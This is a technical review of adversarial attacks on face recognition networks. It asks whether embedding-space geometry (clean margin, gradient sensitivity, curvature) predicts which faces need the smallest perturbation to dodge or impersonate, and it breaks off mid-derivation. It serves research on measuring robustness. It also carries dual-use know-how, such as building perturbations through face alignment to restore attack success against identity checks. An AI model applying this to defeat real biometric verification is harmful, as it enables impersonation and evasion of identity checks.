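# Whether embedding-space geometry predicts which faces are vulnerable to adversarial attack

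## How a face recognition network decides, and how an attack changes the decision

Face recognition software compares face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones, payment services and border posts use it to check identity. Since the mid-2010s, the leading systems have been deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs to turn a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. These networks make few mistakes on ordinary photographs but far more on photographs that someone has deliberately altered, even when the changes are too faint for a person to notice. Some faces can be attacked with fainter changes than others, which raises the question of whether the embeddings of unaltered images predict which faces are easiest to attack.

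### From photograph to decision

First, a separate program called a detector finds the face in the photograph and draws a box around it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes how deployed systems then align the face. Software locates five landmarks on it, rotates, scales and shifts the picture to match them as closely as possible to a fixed template, and crops the result. The crop is often only 112 by 112 pixels. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that extra alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential network from 2015, from 98.87% with a plain centre crop to 99.63% on a standard test set. Alignment also affects attacks, because a pixel change made for one crop can lose much of its effect on another.

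The network then maps the crop *x* to its embedding *f(x)*, a vector that commonly has 512 entries. Most current systems scale this vector to length one, so every face becomes a point on a high-dimensional sphere and only the vector's direction matters. Training moves images of the same person closer together on the sphere and images of different people further apart.

Last comes the comparison. When a person enrols, the system stores the embedding of a reference image *r*. When a new image arrives, the system computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which for unit vectors is simply their inner product:

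*s* = *f(x)* · *f(r)*

The cosine similarity *s* between two face embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If *s* reaches the threshold τ, the system declares a match.

Some papers instead use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance *d* between the two points. Expanding the square gives *d*² = 2 − 2*s*, so *s* = 1 − *d*²/2. The two measures put pairs in the same order but give very different numbers. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on 15 ordinary face networks, gives its thresholds as squared distances. Its threshold for ArcFace, a widely used network, is *d*² = 1.432, which is equivalent to a distance of about 1.20, a cosine similarity of 0.284 and an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Other papers use the "cosine distance" 1 − *s*, which would be 0.716 for the same threshold.

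### Where the threshold comes from

No value of *s* marks a natural border between "same" and "different". The operator picks an error rate and lets that fix the threshold. The usual choice is the false match rate (FMR), the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. For a test set *P* of such pairs,

FMR(τ) = (number of pairs in *P* with *s* ≥ τ) / |*P*|

To set a threshold for a target false match rate (FMR), an operator computes the similarity of many pairs of different people's faces, sorts the values, and picks the one that only the target share of pairs exceeds. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the FMR as the success rate of a "zero-effort impostor", who presents an ordinary face and hopes to pass for the enrolled person. A deliberate attack is meaningful only if it succeeds more often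 than that.

Parlayıcı and colleagues carried out the procedure on 500 clean images, which form 124,750 pairs, at a target rate of 1%. On aligned crops, the thresholds were 0.179 for the network IR152, 0.271 for IRSE50, 0.288 for MobileFace and 0.467 for FaceNet. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore a match on the first three networks and a rejection on FaceNet. Raw similarities from different networks are not comparable, and neither are distances to a threshold unless rescaled. Changing how images are cropped also shifts the similarities, even on the same network, so the operator has to set the threshold again.

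A false match rate (FMR) of 1% would be lax for a door or a bank account. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026), the largest distance at which ArcFace accepts a pair as a match falls from 0.76 at an FMR of one in a thousand to 0.69 at one in ten thousand and 0.62 at one in a hundred thousand. For a study of demographic differences, the US standards institute NIST (2019) set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of three in a hundred thousand on police mugshots, then applied that threshold unchanged to every other comparison. A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine users.

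So far the system has compared one image with one reference, which is verification. In identification it searches a whole gallery of enrolled people, and each one is another chance of a false match. NIST (2019), in its separate tests of identification, accordingly writes the false positive identification rate as a function of two quantities, the number enrolled and the threshold. Paik and colleagues treat the *N* enrolled people as independent draws from the population. If ρ is the chance of matching any one of them, the chance of matching at least one is

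1 − (1 − ρ)^*N*

If ρ is one in 100,000, a gallery of 10,000 people gives about a 10% chance of a false match, and a gallery of 100,000 gives 63%. The formula uses a single ρ for everyone, but some faces match strangers far more often than others do.

### What an attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small pattern δ that an attacker adds to the pixels of an image *x* so that the system decides wrongly about *x* + δ. The attacker does not change the network, the threshold or the stored reference. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of someone else.

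Most papers measure the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²), so a limit on it allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest hardly change. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 levels. The two norms differ greatly in scale. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values, and changing every value by one level gives an l-infinity norm of 1 and an l2 norm of about 194. Yang and colleagues divide the l2 norm by the square root of the number of values, which brings this example back to 1. Anyone comparing budgets between papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

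The attacker's access to the network matters as much as the budget. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's full architecture and parameters and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this information, so they often build the perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the real one. This method relies on transferability, which *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) defines as the capacity of an altered image to affect networks other than the one used to make it.

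Three gradient attacks recur in the experiments. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) computes which direction of change in each pixel shifts the similarity fastest, then changes each pixel by the full permitted amount in that direction in a single step. BIM (the basic iterative method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) take many small steps, recompute the direction after each, and return the image to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

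An attacker with white-box access needs to change an image very little. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest l-infinity budget at which BIM succeeded on each test pair. For ArcFace, the median was 1.53 levels out of 255 for breaking a match and 1.20 for creating one. No median among the 15 undefended networks was above 1.78. Because such small budgets suffice for the typical pair, sorting faces into "vulnerable" and "safe" is of little use in this setting. It is more useful to predict how the required budget differs between faces.

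### Dodging and impersonation

The two aims in that experiment are called dodging and impersonation. In dodging, the attacker tries to stop an image from matching its own person, so *f(x + δ)* · *f(r)* must fall below τ, where *r* is that person's reference. In impersonation, the attacker tries to make the image match somebody else, so *f(x + δ)* · *f(t)* must reach τ, where *t* is the victim's reference. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) classifies attacks by how many people the altered image should match and how many it should avoid matching, with none, one or several on each side. Ordinary dodging is "match nobody, avoid one" and ordinary impersonation is "match one, avoid nobody". The scheme also includes master faces, which match as many people as possible.

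Whether impersonation is harder than dodging depends on the threshold. Raising it makes every impersonation harder and every dodge easier, whatever the face. Surveys tend to describe impersonation as harder, and Vakhshiteh and colleagues reason that an attack without a chosen target has more ways to succeed. Yang and colleagues also call impersonation harder, but in their white-box tests the median l-infinity perturbation BIM needed was smaller for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of 15 networks, all except FaceNet. The threshold probably explains part of this. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds for best overall accuracy on a standard test set, and at a cosine threshold of 0.284, the similarity between two strangers does not have to increase much for them to match.

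A face recognition system compares an image with each reference separately, so an altered image can match the victim and still match the attacker. This cannot happen in an ordinary image classifier, which gives each image only one label. Suppose two people's reference embeddings are at right angles. A point halfway between them on the sphere has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, far above ArcFace's threshold of 0.284, so it matches both. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, call such images multi-identity samples and report finding them even among unaltered photographs.

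Zhou and colleagues altered images with full access to MobileFace, under an l-infinity budget of 10 levels and with thresholds set at an FMR of one in a thousand. A standard impersonation attack succeeded on average 25.6% of the time against black-box networks. The same attack achieved dodging on 99.2% of images against MobileFace itself, but on only 2.2% against IR152 and 18.2% against FaceNet. Zhou and colleagues explain that the optimisation carries the image just across the victim's boundary. On the network used to make the attack, the image also leaves the attacker's own region. On another network both boundaries lie elsewhere, so an image that has only just entered the victim's region may still be inside the attacker's.

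A quantity that predicts who is easy to impersonate may therefore fail to predict who can dodge, so the two claims need separate tests.

### Whose vulnerability?

Impersonation involves two people's faces, one in the altered image and one on file, and "vulnerable" can describe either. An image is vulnerable if a small change makes it pass for other people. An enrolled person is vulnerable if other people's images need only a small change to pass for that person. In dodging, both faces belong to the same person, although the altered image and the one on file are different photographs.

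In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) measured how the difficulty of impersonation varies with the target and with the attacker. They attacked VGG-Face, a network that sorts images among 2,622 celebrities, and recorded the root-mean-square pixel change that each success required. One attacker's photograph needed a change of 0.88 levels to pass for one celebrity, 1.65 for a second and 2.26 for a third. Then they held the change at 2 levels, about the point where it becomes visible, and varied the attacker. One attacker could pass for 58% of the other celebrities, another for 17.7% and a third for 6.5%.

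These look like stable traits of easy targets and gifted impostors, but a small test in the same paper, with four attackers and ten targets, shows a less consistent pattern. All four attackers needed a fairly large amount of noise to impersonate one target, from 2.12 to 2.75 levels. For another target, two attackers needed less than 2 levels, the third needed 3.15 and the fourth 5.96. Much of the difficulty evidently depends on the pair rather than on either face alone. Resemblance explains some of it. At a noise limit of 1.5 levels, young white men impersonated one another 25.65% of the time, compared with 10.4% for randomly chosen pairs. VGG-Face as used here is an older system that picks a label from a fixed list rather than comparing embeddings with a threshold. The exact figures therefore do not carry over to current verification systems, but the distinction between source, target and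 pair does.

### The question in exact form

For a given network, threshold, attack and aim, every image has a minimum budget, the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. Embedding-space geometry predicts vulnerability if a number computed from the clean embeddings, before any attack, ranks faces in roughly the order of their minimum budgets. The ranking has to be better than chance, and ideally better than one based on any simpler number already available, but the number doesn't have to estimate the budget itself. For impersonation, it may describe the image, the enrolled person or the two together.

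The position of a face's embedding ought to help predict how vulnerable the face is, because an attack works by moving the embedding across a threshold. But the attacker moves it by changing pixels, and two images equally far from the threshold can need very different amounts of pixel change if the network is more sensitive to changes in one than in the other.

The candidate predictors measure different parts of this process. The clean margin is the gap between an unattacked pair's similarity and the threshold. Local sensitivity is how far the embedding moves per unit of pixel change in the worst direction, and computing it requires the network as well as the embeddings. Own-cluster spread is the typical distance between embeddings of different images of the same person, and local impostor density is the number of other people's embeddings nearby. Representation stability is how little an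 embedding moves under harmless image changes such as random noise or different lighting.

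## Measuring how vulnerable one image is, and testing a predictor of it

Researchers measure vulnerability either by attacking every image at a fixed perturbation budget and reporting the success rate, or by finding the smallest budget at which an attack on each image succeeds. Yang and colleagues find this minimum by binary search. The experimenter attacks the image at the middle of a range of budgets, keeps the lower half if the attack succeeds and the upper half if it fails, and repeats. Starting from a range of 0 to 16 levels, ten attacks narrow the minimum budget to within a sixty-fourth of a level. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) applies the same search, pair by pair, to PGD attacks on the face network CosFace.

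Minimum budgets contain all the information in the success rates. The attack success rate at any budget ε is the share of images whose minimum budget is no larger than ε, so a single round of searches gives the whole curve of success against budget. A test at one budget only sorts images into two groups and leaves the images within each group tied. If an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 images, the result orders only the 900 pairs with one success and one failure, out of 4,950 pairs in total. Even a 50-50 split would order only 2,500. White-box attacks on undefended face networks typically need less than 2 levels, so an attack at the common budget of 8 levels would succeed on nearly every image and order almost no pairs.

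A real attack can miss the smallest change that would work, so the budget the search finds may be larger than the true minimum. This has little effect on how the images rank if the attack overshoots by a similar proportion on each one.

### How much images differ within one network

If all images had nearly the same minimum budget, there would be little to predict. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) measured how much this budget varies between images for 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. The study ran the binary search with a verifier instead of an attack. A verifier is a program that either finds a change within the budget that alters the label or proves that none exists, so the differences between images cannot be due to a weak attack.

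Images differed widely in how much change they tolerated. On one network, 7% of the training images failed at a budget of 0.012 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 levels out of 255. Another 27% failed by 0.04, about 10 levels, and the remaining 66% did not fail at that budget. For 11 of the 12 networks, the budgets at which images failed were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. This makes it natural to compare images by ratios, such as one image tolerating two or three times as much change as another.

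Comparing networks at a single budget can be misleading, because their ranking can change with the budget. In the same data, a second network kept 100% of its images intact at a budget of 0.012, against 93% for the first, but 49% at 0.04, against 66% for the first.

Bosman and colleagues also asked whether the same images are fragile on every network. They compared pairs of networks using the Spearman correlation, an ordinary correlation computed on ranks. It averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where individual pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the image, but much of it depends on the network. The networks were small digit classifiers, and exact verification does not scale to a modern face network. Li and colleagues found wide differences between attackers and between targets, which suggests that vulnerability varies a good deal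 among faces too.

### Which photograph serves as the reference

In many dodging experiments, the reference is the clean copy of the photograph that the attacker altered. The two are identical before the attack, so their similarity is 1 and every image has the same clean margin, 1 − τ. The clean margin therefore cannot predict which images are more vulnerable. Images still differ in their minimum budgets, but only because the similarity falls faster for some than for others as the pixels change.

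A deployed system compares a new image with a different photograph of the same person. Differences in pose, age and lighting make the clean similarity vary between pairs, so some pairs start much closer to the threshold than others. An experiment on the clean margin needs to use different photographs of each person.

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested dodging attacks on photographs of 142 celebrities, comparing each attacked image both with its own clean copy and with one to nine other photographs of the same person. Their standard attack was MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next, with a budget of 16 levels. With whole photographs as input, the attack succeeded on 74.7% of images when the reference was the clean copy. It succeeded on 92.1% when the references were the other photographs, even though the attacked image then had to match none of them.

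They set every threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, which meant raising it as the number of reference photographs grew. On the network IR152, the threshold rose from 0.228 with one reference to 0.322 with nine. Changing the number of references therefore changes the threshold, so a ranking of faces made with one reference may not hold with several.

### The alignment step

Most of the work by Parlayıcı and colleagues concerns what the network receives as input. They studied tools that people use to perturb their photographs before posting them, so that face recognition systems fail to match the photographs. In this literature, dodging success is called protection, and published figures exceed 90%. They examined thirteen such methods from 2021 to 2026 and read the evaluation code where it had been released. Only one method, TIP-IM from 2021, had an evaluation that detected and aligned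 faces. Most of the other evaluations shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size or cropped it to a detector's box.

To measure this effect, they altered 1,000 photographs and scored the same files twice, first as whole images and then after detection, alignment and cropping. For each attack, they built the perturbation with three networks and tested it on a fourth. MI-FGSM's dodging success fell from 54.8% on whole images to 24.4% after cropping, a loss of 56% of its protection. The second attack, from the same group's earlier work, uses a network to set how much each pixel may change and concentrates the changes on the face. Its success fell from 92.9% to 86.0%, a loss of 7%.

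Cropping away the background was not the main cause. When Parlayıcı and colleagues introduced the steps of alignment one at a time, cropping cost the two attacks 4.7 and 0.4 percentage points, while resampling the pixels on a new grid cost them 26.6 and 9.5. Two separate mechanisms lie behind the resampling loss:

- MI-FGSM's fine-grained pattern works only on the pixel grid for which the attacker computed it. Moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel cost it 55.5 points on IR152.
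- The face-concentrating attack uses smoother patterns, and the same shift cost it at most 3.5 points on any network. It loses strength because alignment shows the network a face 1.28 times as large as the whole-image method does.

An attacker who knows about alignment can avoid most of the drop in success by including alignment when computing the perturbation. This raised MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned crops from 24.4% to 74.6%, and the other attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%.

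The choice of input also changed the ranking of methods. TIP-IM, which computes its perturbation on the aligned crop, scored 17.8% on whole images but 42.9% on aligned ones. In a matched comparison of four methods, it came last by 42.4 points on whole images but scored among the other three on aligned ones. Results from commercial systems were closer to those of the aligned test. On 99 photographs altered with MI-FGSM, the laboratory figure was 72.0% for whole images and 13.0% for aligned crops, and the figure for Face++ was 13.1%.

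Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, studied how the choice of face detector affects an attack. They attacked ArcFace with full access to the network, but the attacker and the system could use different detectors. With one mismatched pair of detectors, an attack that had succeeded on every image succeeded on only 22%. The interpolation method, the rule for computing pixel values when an image shrinks, made little difference. Building the perturbation over several detectors and interpolation methods at once improved its transfer by up to 27%.

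Croft and colleagues used images that were already aligned and did not study alignment itself. When a system aligns faces after detection, the choice of detector seems to matter much less. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, MI-FGSM scored 24.4% with one detector and 25.2% with another, because the two detectors' landmarks produced nearly the same crop.

These experiments rank attacks rather than faces, but how a photograph is prepared can also change how faces rank. When a whole photograph is shrunk, the size of the face depends on the photographer's framing, so two faces can reach the network at quite different scales. Alignment reduces this difference by fixing the distance between the eyes. A predictor computed from aligned crops therefore needs to be tested against minimum budgets from attacks on aligned crops.

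### The threshold

Nine of the thirteen methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed use thresholds from one table, whose earliest datable appearance is in a code release from July 2021. No paper in the chain explains how the values were computed. They are 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace, and they are supposed to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, meaning that 1% of pairs of different people are accepted as matches. The measured rates were 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole images. Whole images share backgrounds and framing, which makes the network's embeddings of different people more similar, so the thresholds for them should have been higher.

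A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran two published impersonation methods themselves, correcting the thresholds reduced the success rate of one from 30.2% to 14.1% and of the other from 31.6% to 14.7%. Coverage by master faces also shrinks as the threshold rises. Neither impersonation method showed a loss from alignment with the corrected thresholds, so the evidence for such a loss concerns dodging.

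Changing the threshold can also reverse which of two faces is more vulnerable. Suppose that face A has a similarity of 0.9 to its reference and loses 0.3 per level of pixel change, while face B starts at 0.5 and loses 0.1 per level. With a threshold of 0.2, dodging takes 2.3 levels for A and 3 for B, so A is more vulnerable. With a threshold of 0.4, it takes 1.7 levels for A and 1 for B, so B is more vulnerable. Real similarities do not fall in straight lines, but the same reversal can occur whenever two faces differ in their starting similarity and how fast it falls.

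### A measure in which the thresholds cancel

The losses of 56% and 7% come from differences between success rates, and such differences depend heavily on the budget. When an attack almost never succeeds on whole images, alignment has little success to remove, and when it almost always succeeds, alignment can weaken it considerably without changing many decisions. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this by running MI-FGSM at six budgets on 300 photographs. The last column of the table gives their alternative measure, the paired cosine shift.

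| Budget (levels of 255) | Dodging success on whole images | Change after alignment (points) | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 | −0.028 |

The change in success varies 8.2-fold over these budgets, and the cosine shift only 1.34-fold.

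To derive the shift, let *s*_w be the similarity between an altered photograph and its own clean copy when the network sees whole images, and let τ_w be the threshold for whole images. Let *s*_a and τ_a be the same quantities for aligned crops. The amount by which dodging succeeds is

*m*_w = τ_w − *s*_w on whole images, and *m*_a = τ_a − *s*_a on aligned crops.

Moving from whole images to aligned crops changes this amount by

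*m*_a − *m*_w = (τ_a − τ_w) − (*s*_a − *s*_w)

Part of this change has nothing to do with the attack. A photograph that nobody has altered is identical to its clean copy, so both similarities are 1, the second bracket is zero, and the change is τ_a − τ_w. Subtracting this baseline leaves

Δcos = *s*_w − *s*_a

A negative value means that the altered photograph stays closer to its clean copy after alignment, so the whole-image test overstated the protection. The cosine shift uses neither threshold, so rejecting the thresholds is no reason to reject it.

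The baseline is this simple only because the reference is the photograph's own clean copy. If the reference is a different photograph, the clean similarities *c*_w and *c*_a are no longer 1, so the same subtraction gives (*s*_w − *c*_w) − (*s*_a − *c*_a). The thresholds still cancel.

By this measure, alignment affected three newer networks 2.2 times as much as the four standard ones for MI-FGSM, and 10.7 times as much for the face-concentrating attack. The shift for MobileFace, one of the standard networks, was in the opposite direction from the others in five of six combinations of dataset and attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues could explain only about half of that anomaly.

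The cosine shift measures how far a change of input moves a similarity score. Converting it into an error rate requires a threshold and a population, so it cannot replace the minimum budget as a measure of vulnerability. It does show why a predictor should not be judged by differences in success rate at a single budget, since these can look large or small for reasons unrelated to the faces.

### Scoring a predictor

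Once every image has a minimum budget and a predicted rank, the two orders can be compared with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of images. A pair is concordant if the image that the predictor ranks as more robust also has the larger minimum budget, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and no ties,

Kendall's tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

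Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for an exactly reversed one. The share of pairs in the correct order is *C* / (*C* + *D*), which equals (1 + tau) / 2. A tau of 0.45 therefore means the predictor orders about 72% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Studies of how distinctive each person's face is use these measures.

Treating pairs of images as independent observations can make a result look more certain than it is, because each image in a set of 500 appears in 499 pairs. To estimate the uncertainty in tau, an experimenter should resample images, or people if each person contributes several images.

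The choice of images to rank together also matters. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, attacked aligned crops at fixed budgets with FGSM and PGD, and found that making two different people match was easier than breaking a true match. A predictor could therefore get a high tau on a mixed set just by telling the two kinds of pairs apart, which is another reason to score dodging and impersonation separately.

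Three other kinds of result can resemble a successful prediction of which faces are vulnerable:

- **Correlation across networks.** Suppose that networks with tightly clustered embeddings resist attacks better on average. It does not follow that, within one network, the people with the tightest clusters resist best. The networks may differ in size, training data or much else.
- **A fit to the data that suggested it.** A researcher who tries many geometric measures and reports the best will find some correlation by luck. The measure has to work on people who played no part in choosing it. Mahmoudifar followed this rule for the threshold, choosing it on one set of people and testing on another.
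- **Detection after an attack.** A detector receives an image that may already contain a perturbation and tries to tell whether it does. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), for example, examines how far altered images lie from the centre of their class. A detector could be perfect and still give no clue as to which clean faces are easiest to attack.

### The cheap attack as a baseline

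Anyone who has the network can estimate an image's vulnerability by attacking it. A test of a geometric predictor must include this estimate as a baseline, using an attack that takes much less computation than the one that produced the minimum budgets.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) turns the idea into a defence called Counter-Attack. The system attacks each incoming image within a chosen radius ε. If the attack changes the label, the system flags the image as unsafe and passes it to a person or a slower model. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022) presents an earlier version and describes it as estimating an image's distance from the decision boundary, which equals the minimum budget if the attack is perfect. The method also applies to face verification with a fixed reference, which classifies each image as "match" or "no match".

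If its own attack is perfect, Counter-Attack stops every adversarial image within the radius ε. Suppose an attacker changes a clean image *x* by at most ε to produce an image *x*′ with a different label. Since *x* is also within ε of *x*′, there is at least one nearby image with a different label for the system's attack on *x*′ to find, so the system will flag *x*′.

Marro and Lombardi also proved how hard the tasks are in the worst case. For classifiers made of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, deciding whether an image has an adversarial example within ε is NP-complete. A proposed example is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Fooling Counter-Attack from outside the radius is harder, because the attacker needs an altered image that has the wrong label and no differently labeled image within ε of it. This "there exists one such that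 for all others" structure makes the problem Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Theorists expect such problems to remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step.

The first result also implies that no quick formula, including a geometric one, can give the exact minimum budget for every image on every such network unless every NP problem has a fast solution. But the proof concerns the worst case, so a quick formula might still rank ordinary faces well.

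In practice, imperfect attacks rank images by vulnerability very well. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances for about 2,200 handwritten digits and about 2,300 small colour photographs, using networks small enough for an exact solver. They also ran six standard attacks and a random-noise search on each image and kept the smallest successful change. On average, this change was larger than the exact distance by 4.1% for the digits and 2.2% for the photographs. A linear fit between the estimated and exact distances explained more than 99% of the variation (*R*² of 0.992 and 0.997). A faster version of this set of attacks did about as well and took roughly eight hours on one desktop computer.

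Single attacks did worse, but often not by much:

| Method alone (faster settings) | *R*², digits | *R*², photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| BIM | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| FGSM | 0.761 | 0.847 |
| Random noise | 0.484 | 0.853 |

DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary as if it were flat, gave good results with very few calls to the network. Estimates from random noise put the photographs about 17 times too far from the boundary, but still tracked which images were closer to it.

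These results can be roughly converted to Kendall's tau. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, tau equals (2/π) arcsin *r*. FGSM's *R*² of 0.761 then corresponds to a tau of about 0.67, or 84% of pairs in the right order, and BIM's 0.965 to a tau of about 0.88, or 94%. These figures are approximate because minimum budgets are skewed, and they come from small classifiers rather than face networks. Still, they suggest that a geometric predictor with a tau of 0.45 would rank images by vulnerability less accurately than even a crude attack.

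A geometric predictor could still be useful to someone who has the stored embeddings but no access to the network, or who has too many faces to attack one by one. It could also add information that the low-compute attack misses. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the two combined rank new faces by vulnerability more accurately than the attack alone.

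## Distance to the threshold and the embedding's sensitivity to pixel changes

The amount of pixel change an attack needs depends on how far the similarity score is from the threshold and how much the score shifts per unit of pixel change. Dividing the distance by this rate estimates the smallest pixel change that would carry the score across the threshold.

### The clean margin divided by the sensitivity

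For a small perturbation δ, the similarity changes almost in a straight line:

*s*(*x* + δ) ≈ *s*(*x*) + ∇*s*(*x*) · δ

Here ∇*s*(*x*) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the similarity responds to each pixel value. Among all perturbations with an l2 norm of ε, the one that points along the gradient raises the similarity most, by ε times the gradient's length. The opposite perturbation lowers it by the same amount. The similarity therefore reaches the threshold τ at about

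minimum l2 budget ≈ |*s*(*x*) − τ| / ‖∇*s*(*x*)‖₂

The numerator is the clean margin, and the denominator measures local sensitivity for this pair of images.

Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker's best move is to change every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction helps, as FGSM does. The similarity then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute rates, which is the l1 norm of the gradient, so ‖∇*s*(*x*)‖₁ replaces ‖∇*s*(*x*)‖₂. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) gives the general rule for classifiers that a budget in the *p*-norm requires the *q*-norm of the gradient, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1.

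The choice of norm can change which face looks more vulnerable. Suppose two crops of 37,632 pixel values have gradients with the same l2 norm, but one gradient is spread evenly over all the values and the other is concentrated evenly on 1% of them. Both crops need the same l2 budget for a given margin, but the crop with the concentrated gradient needs ten times the l-infinity budget of the other.

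The clean margin can also rank two images the wrong way round. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and an attacker wants to dodge:

| | Clean similarity | Clean margin | Gradient norm | Estimated l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Image B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Image A starts further from the threshold, but an attacker needs only half as much change to push it across.

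How often such reversals happen depends on how much sensitivity varies between images. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log(budget) ≈ log(margin) − log(sensitivity)

Suppose the two terms on the right are independent and normally distributed. If they vary equally, the margin and the budget have a correlation of 0.71 on the log scale. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.5, so the clean margin orders 75% of pairs correctly. The share of correctly ordered pairs drops to 65% if sensitivity varies twice as much as the margin, and rises to 85% if it varies half as much.

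The margin predicts vulnerability even better if images with large margins also tend to be less sensitive to pixel changes. If sensitivity instead grows in proportion to the margin, the same size of pixel change pushes every image across the threshold, and the margin doesn't predict which faces are more vulnerable.

Some evidence from ordinary image classifiers suggests that distance to the threshold and sensitivity to pixel changes are unrelated. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines 84 trained networks. Among the 48 convolutional ones, how far an image's class scores moved under test perturbations had a Spearman correlation of −0.02 with the image's margin. Most images whose labels flipped had small margins. However, the paper averaged movement over perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

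A gradient is also specific to one photograph of a person. Li and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would let an attacker impersonate a target. They succeeded for 39.9% of pairs when the pattern had to work on one photograph of the attacker, 2.28% when it had to work on two, and 0.6% when it had to work on three. The most damaging direction evidently differs a good deal between photographs of the same face, although the embedding could still be about equally sensitive to changes in each.

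### Correcting for curvature

The straight-line estimate is the first step of DeepFool, which repeats the calculation until it reaches the boundary. A single step will be less accurate than the full method because the similarity does not change linearly with the pixels.

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, add a term for this bend. Let *m* be the margin, *b* the gradient norm and κ the curvature of the margin along the steepest direction. After a step of length *r*, the margin is approximately *m* − *br* + κ*r*²/2. It reaches zero at

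*r* = 2*m* / (*b* + √(*b*² − 2κ*m*))

When κ = 0, the estimate is *m*/*b* again. For image A above, a curvature of −0.7 lowers the estimated budget from 0.5 to 0.41, and a curvature of +0.5 raises it to 0.65. If 2κ*m* exceeds *b*², the curve turns back before it reaches the threshold, and the formula has no real solution. The estimate takes one gradient and one further derivative calculation, without running an attack.

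Xu and colleagues applied the formula to YOLOv8s, a network that detects people in street scenes, where the attacker tries to make it miss a person. They report that the estimate correlated consistently with the computing effort that several attacks needed. Giving more computation to images with higher estimates raised the success rate by up to 5.78% on one dataset and saved up to 11.42 iterations per image. On a harder dataset, it saved 2.25 iterations per image with about the same success rate. Computing effort need not rank images exactly as the minimum budget does, and a pedestrian detector differs from a face network in many ways.

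*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole population of inputs. It defines an "attackability-adjusted margin" and bounds the share of inputs whose margin falls below a given level. The bound assumes that the decision rule, such as a face system's threshold, was not chosen using the same sample.

### When the reference is the image's own copy

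The ratio fails when the reference is the image's own clean copy, as it is for dodging in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023). The similarity starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the ratio gives an infinite budget.

The next term in the expansion solves the problem. It follows from the relation *s* = 1 − *d*²/2, where *d* is now the distance the embedding has moved. For small changes, the embedding moves by *J*δ, where *J* is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each entry of the embedding responds to each pixel value. For a 512-entry embedding of a 112 by 112 colour crop, it has 512 rows and 37,632 columns. Its largest singular value, σ, is the greatest distance the embedding can move per unit of l2 change. The similarity falls to τ when the embedding has moved by √(2(1 − τ)), so

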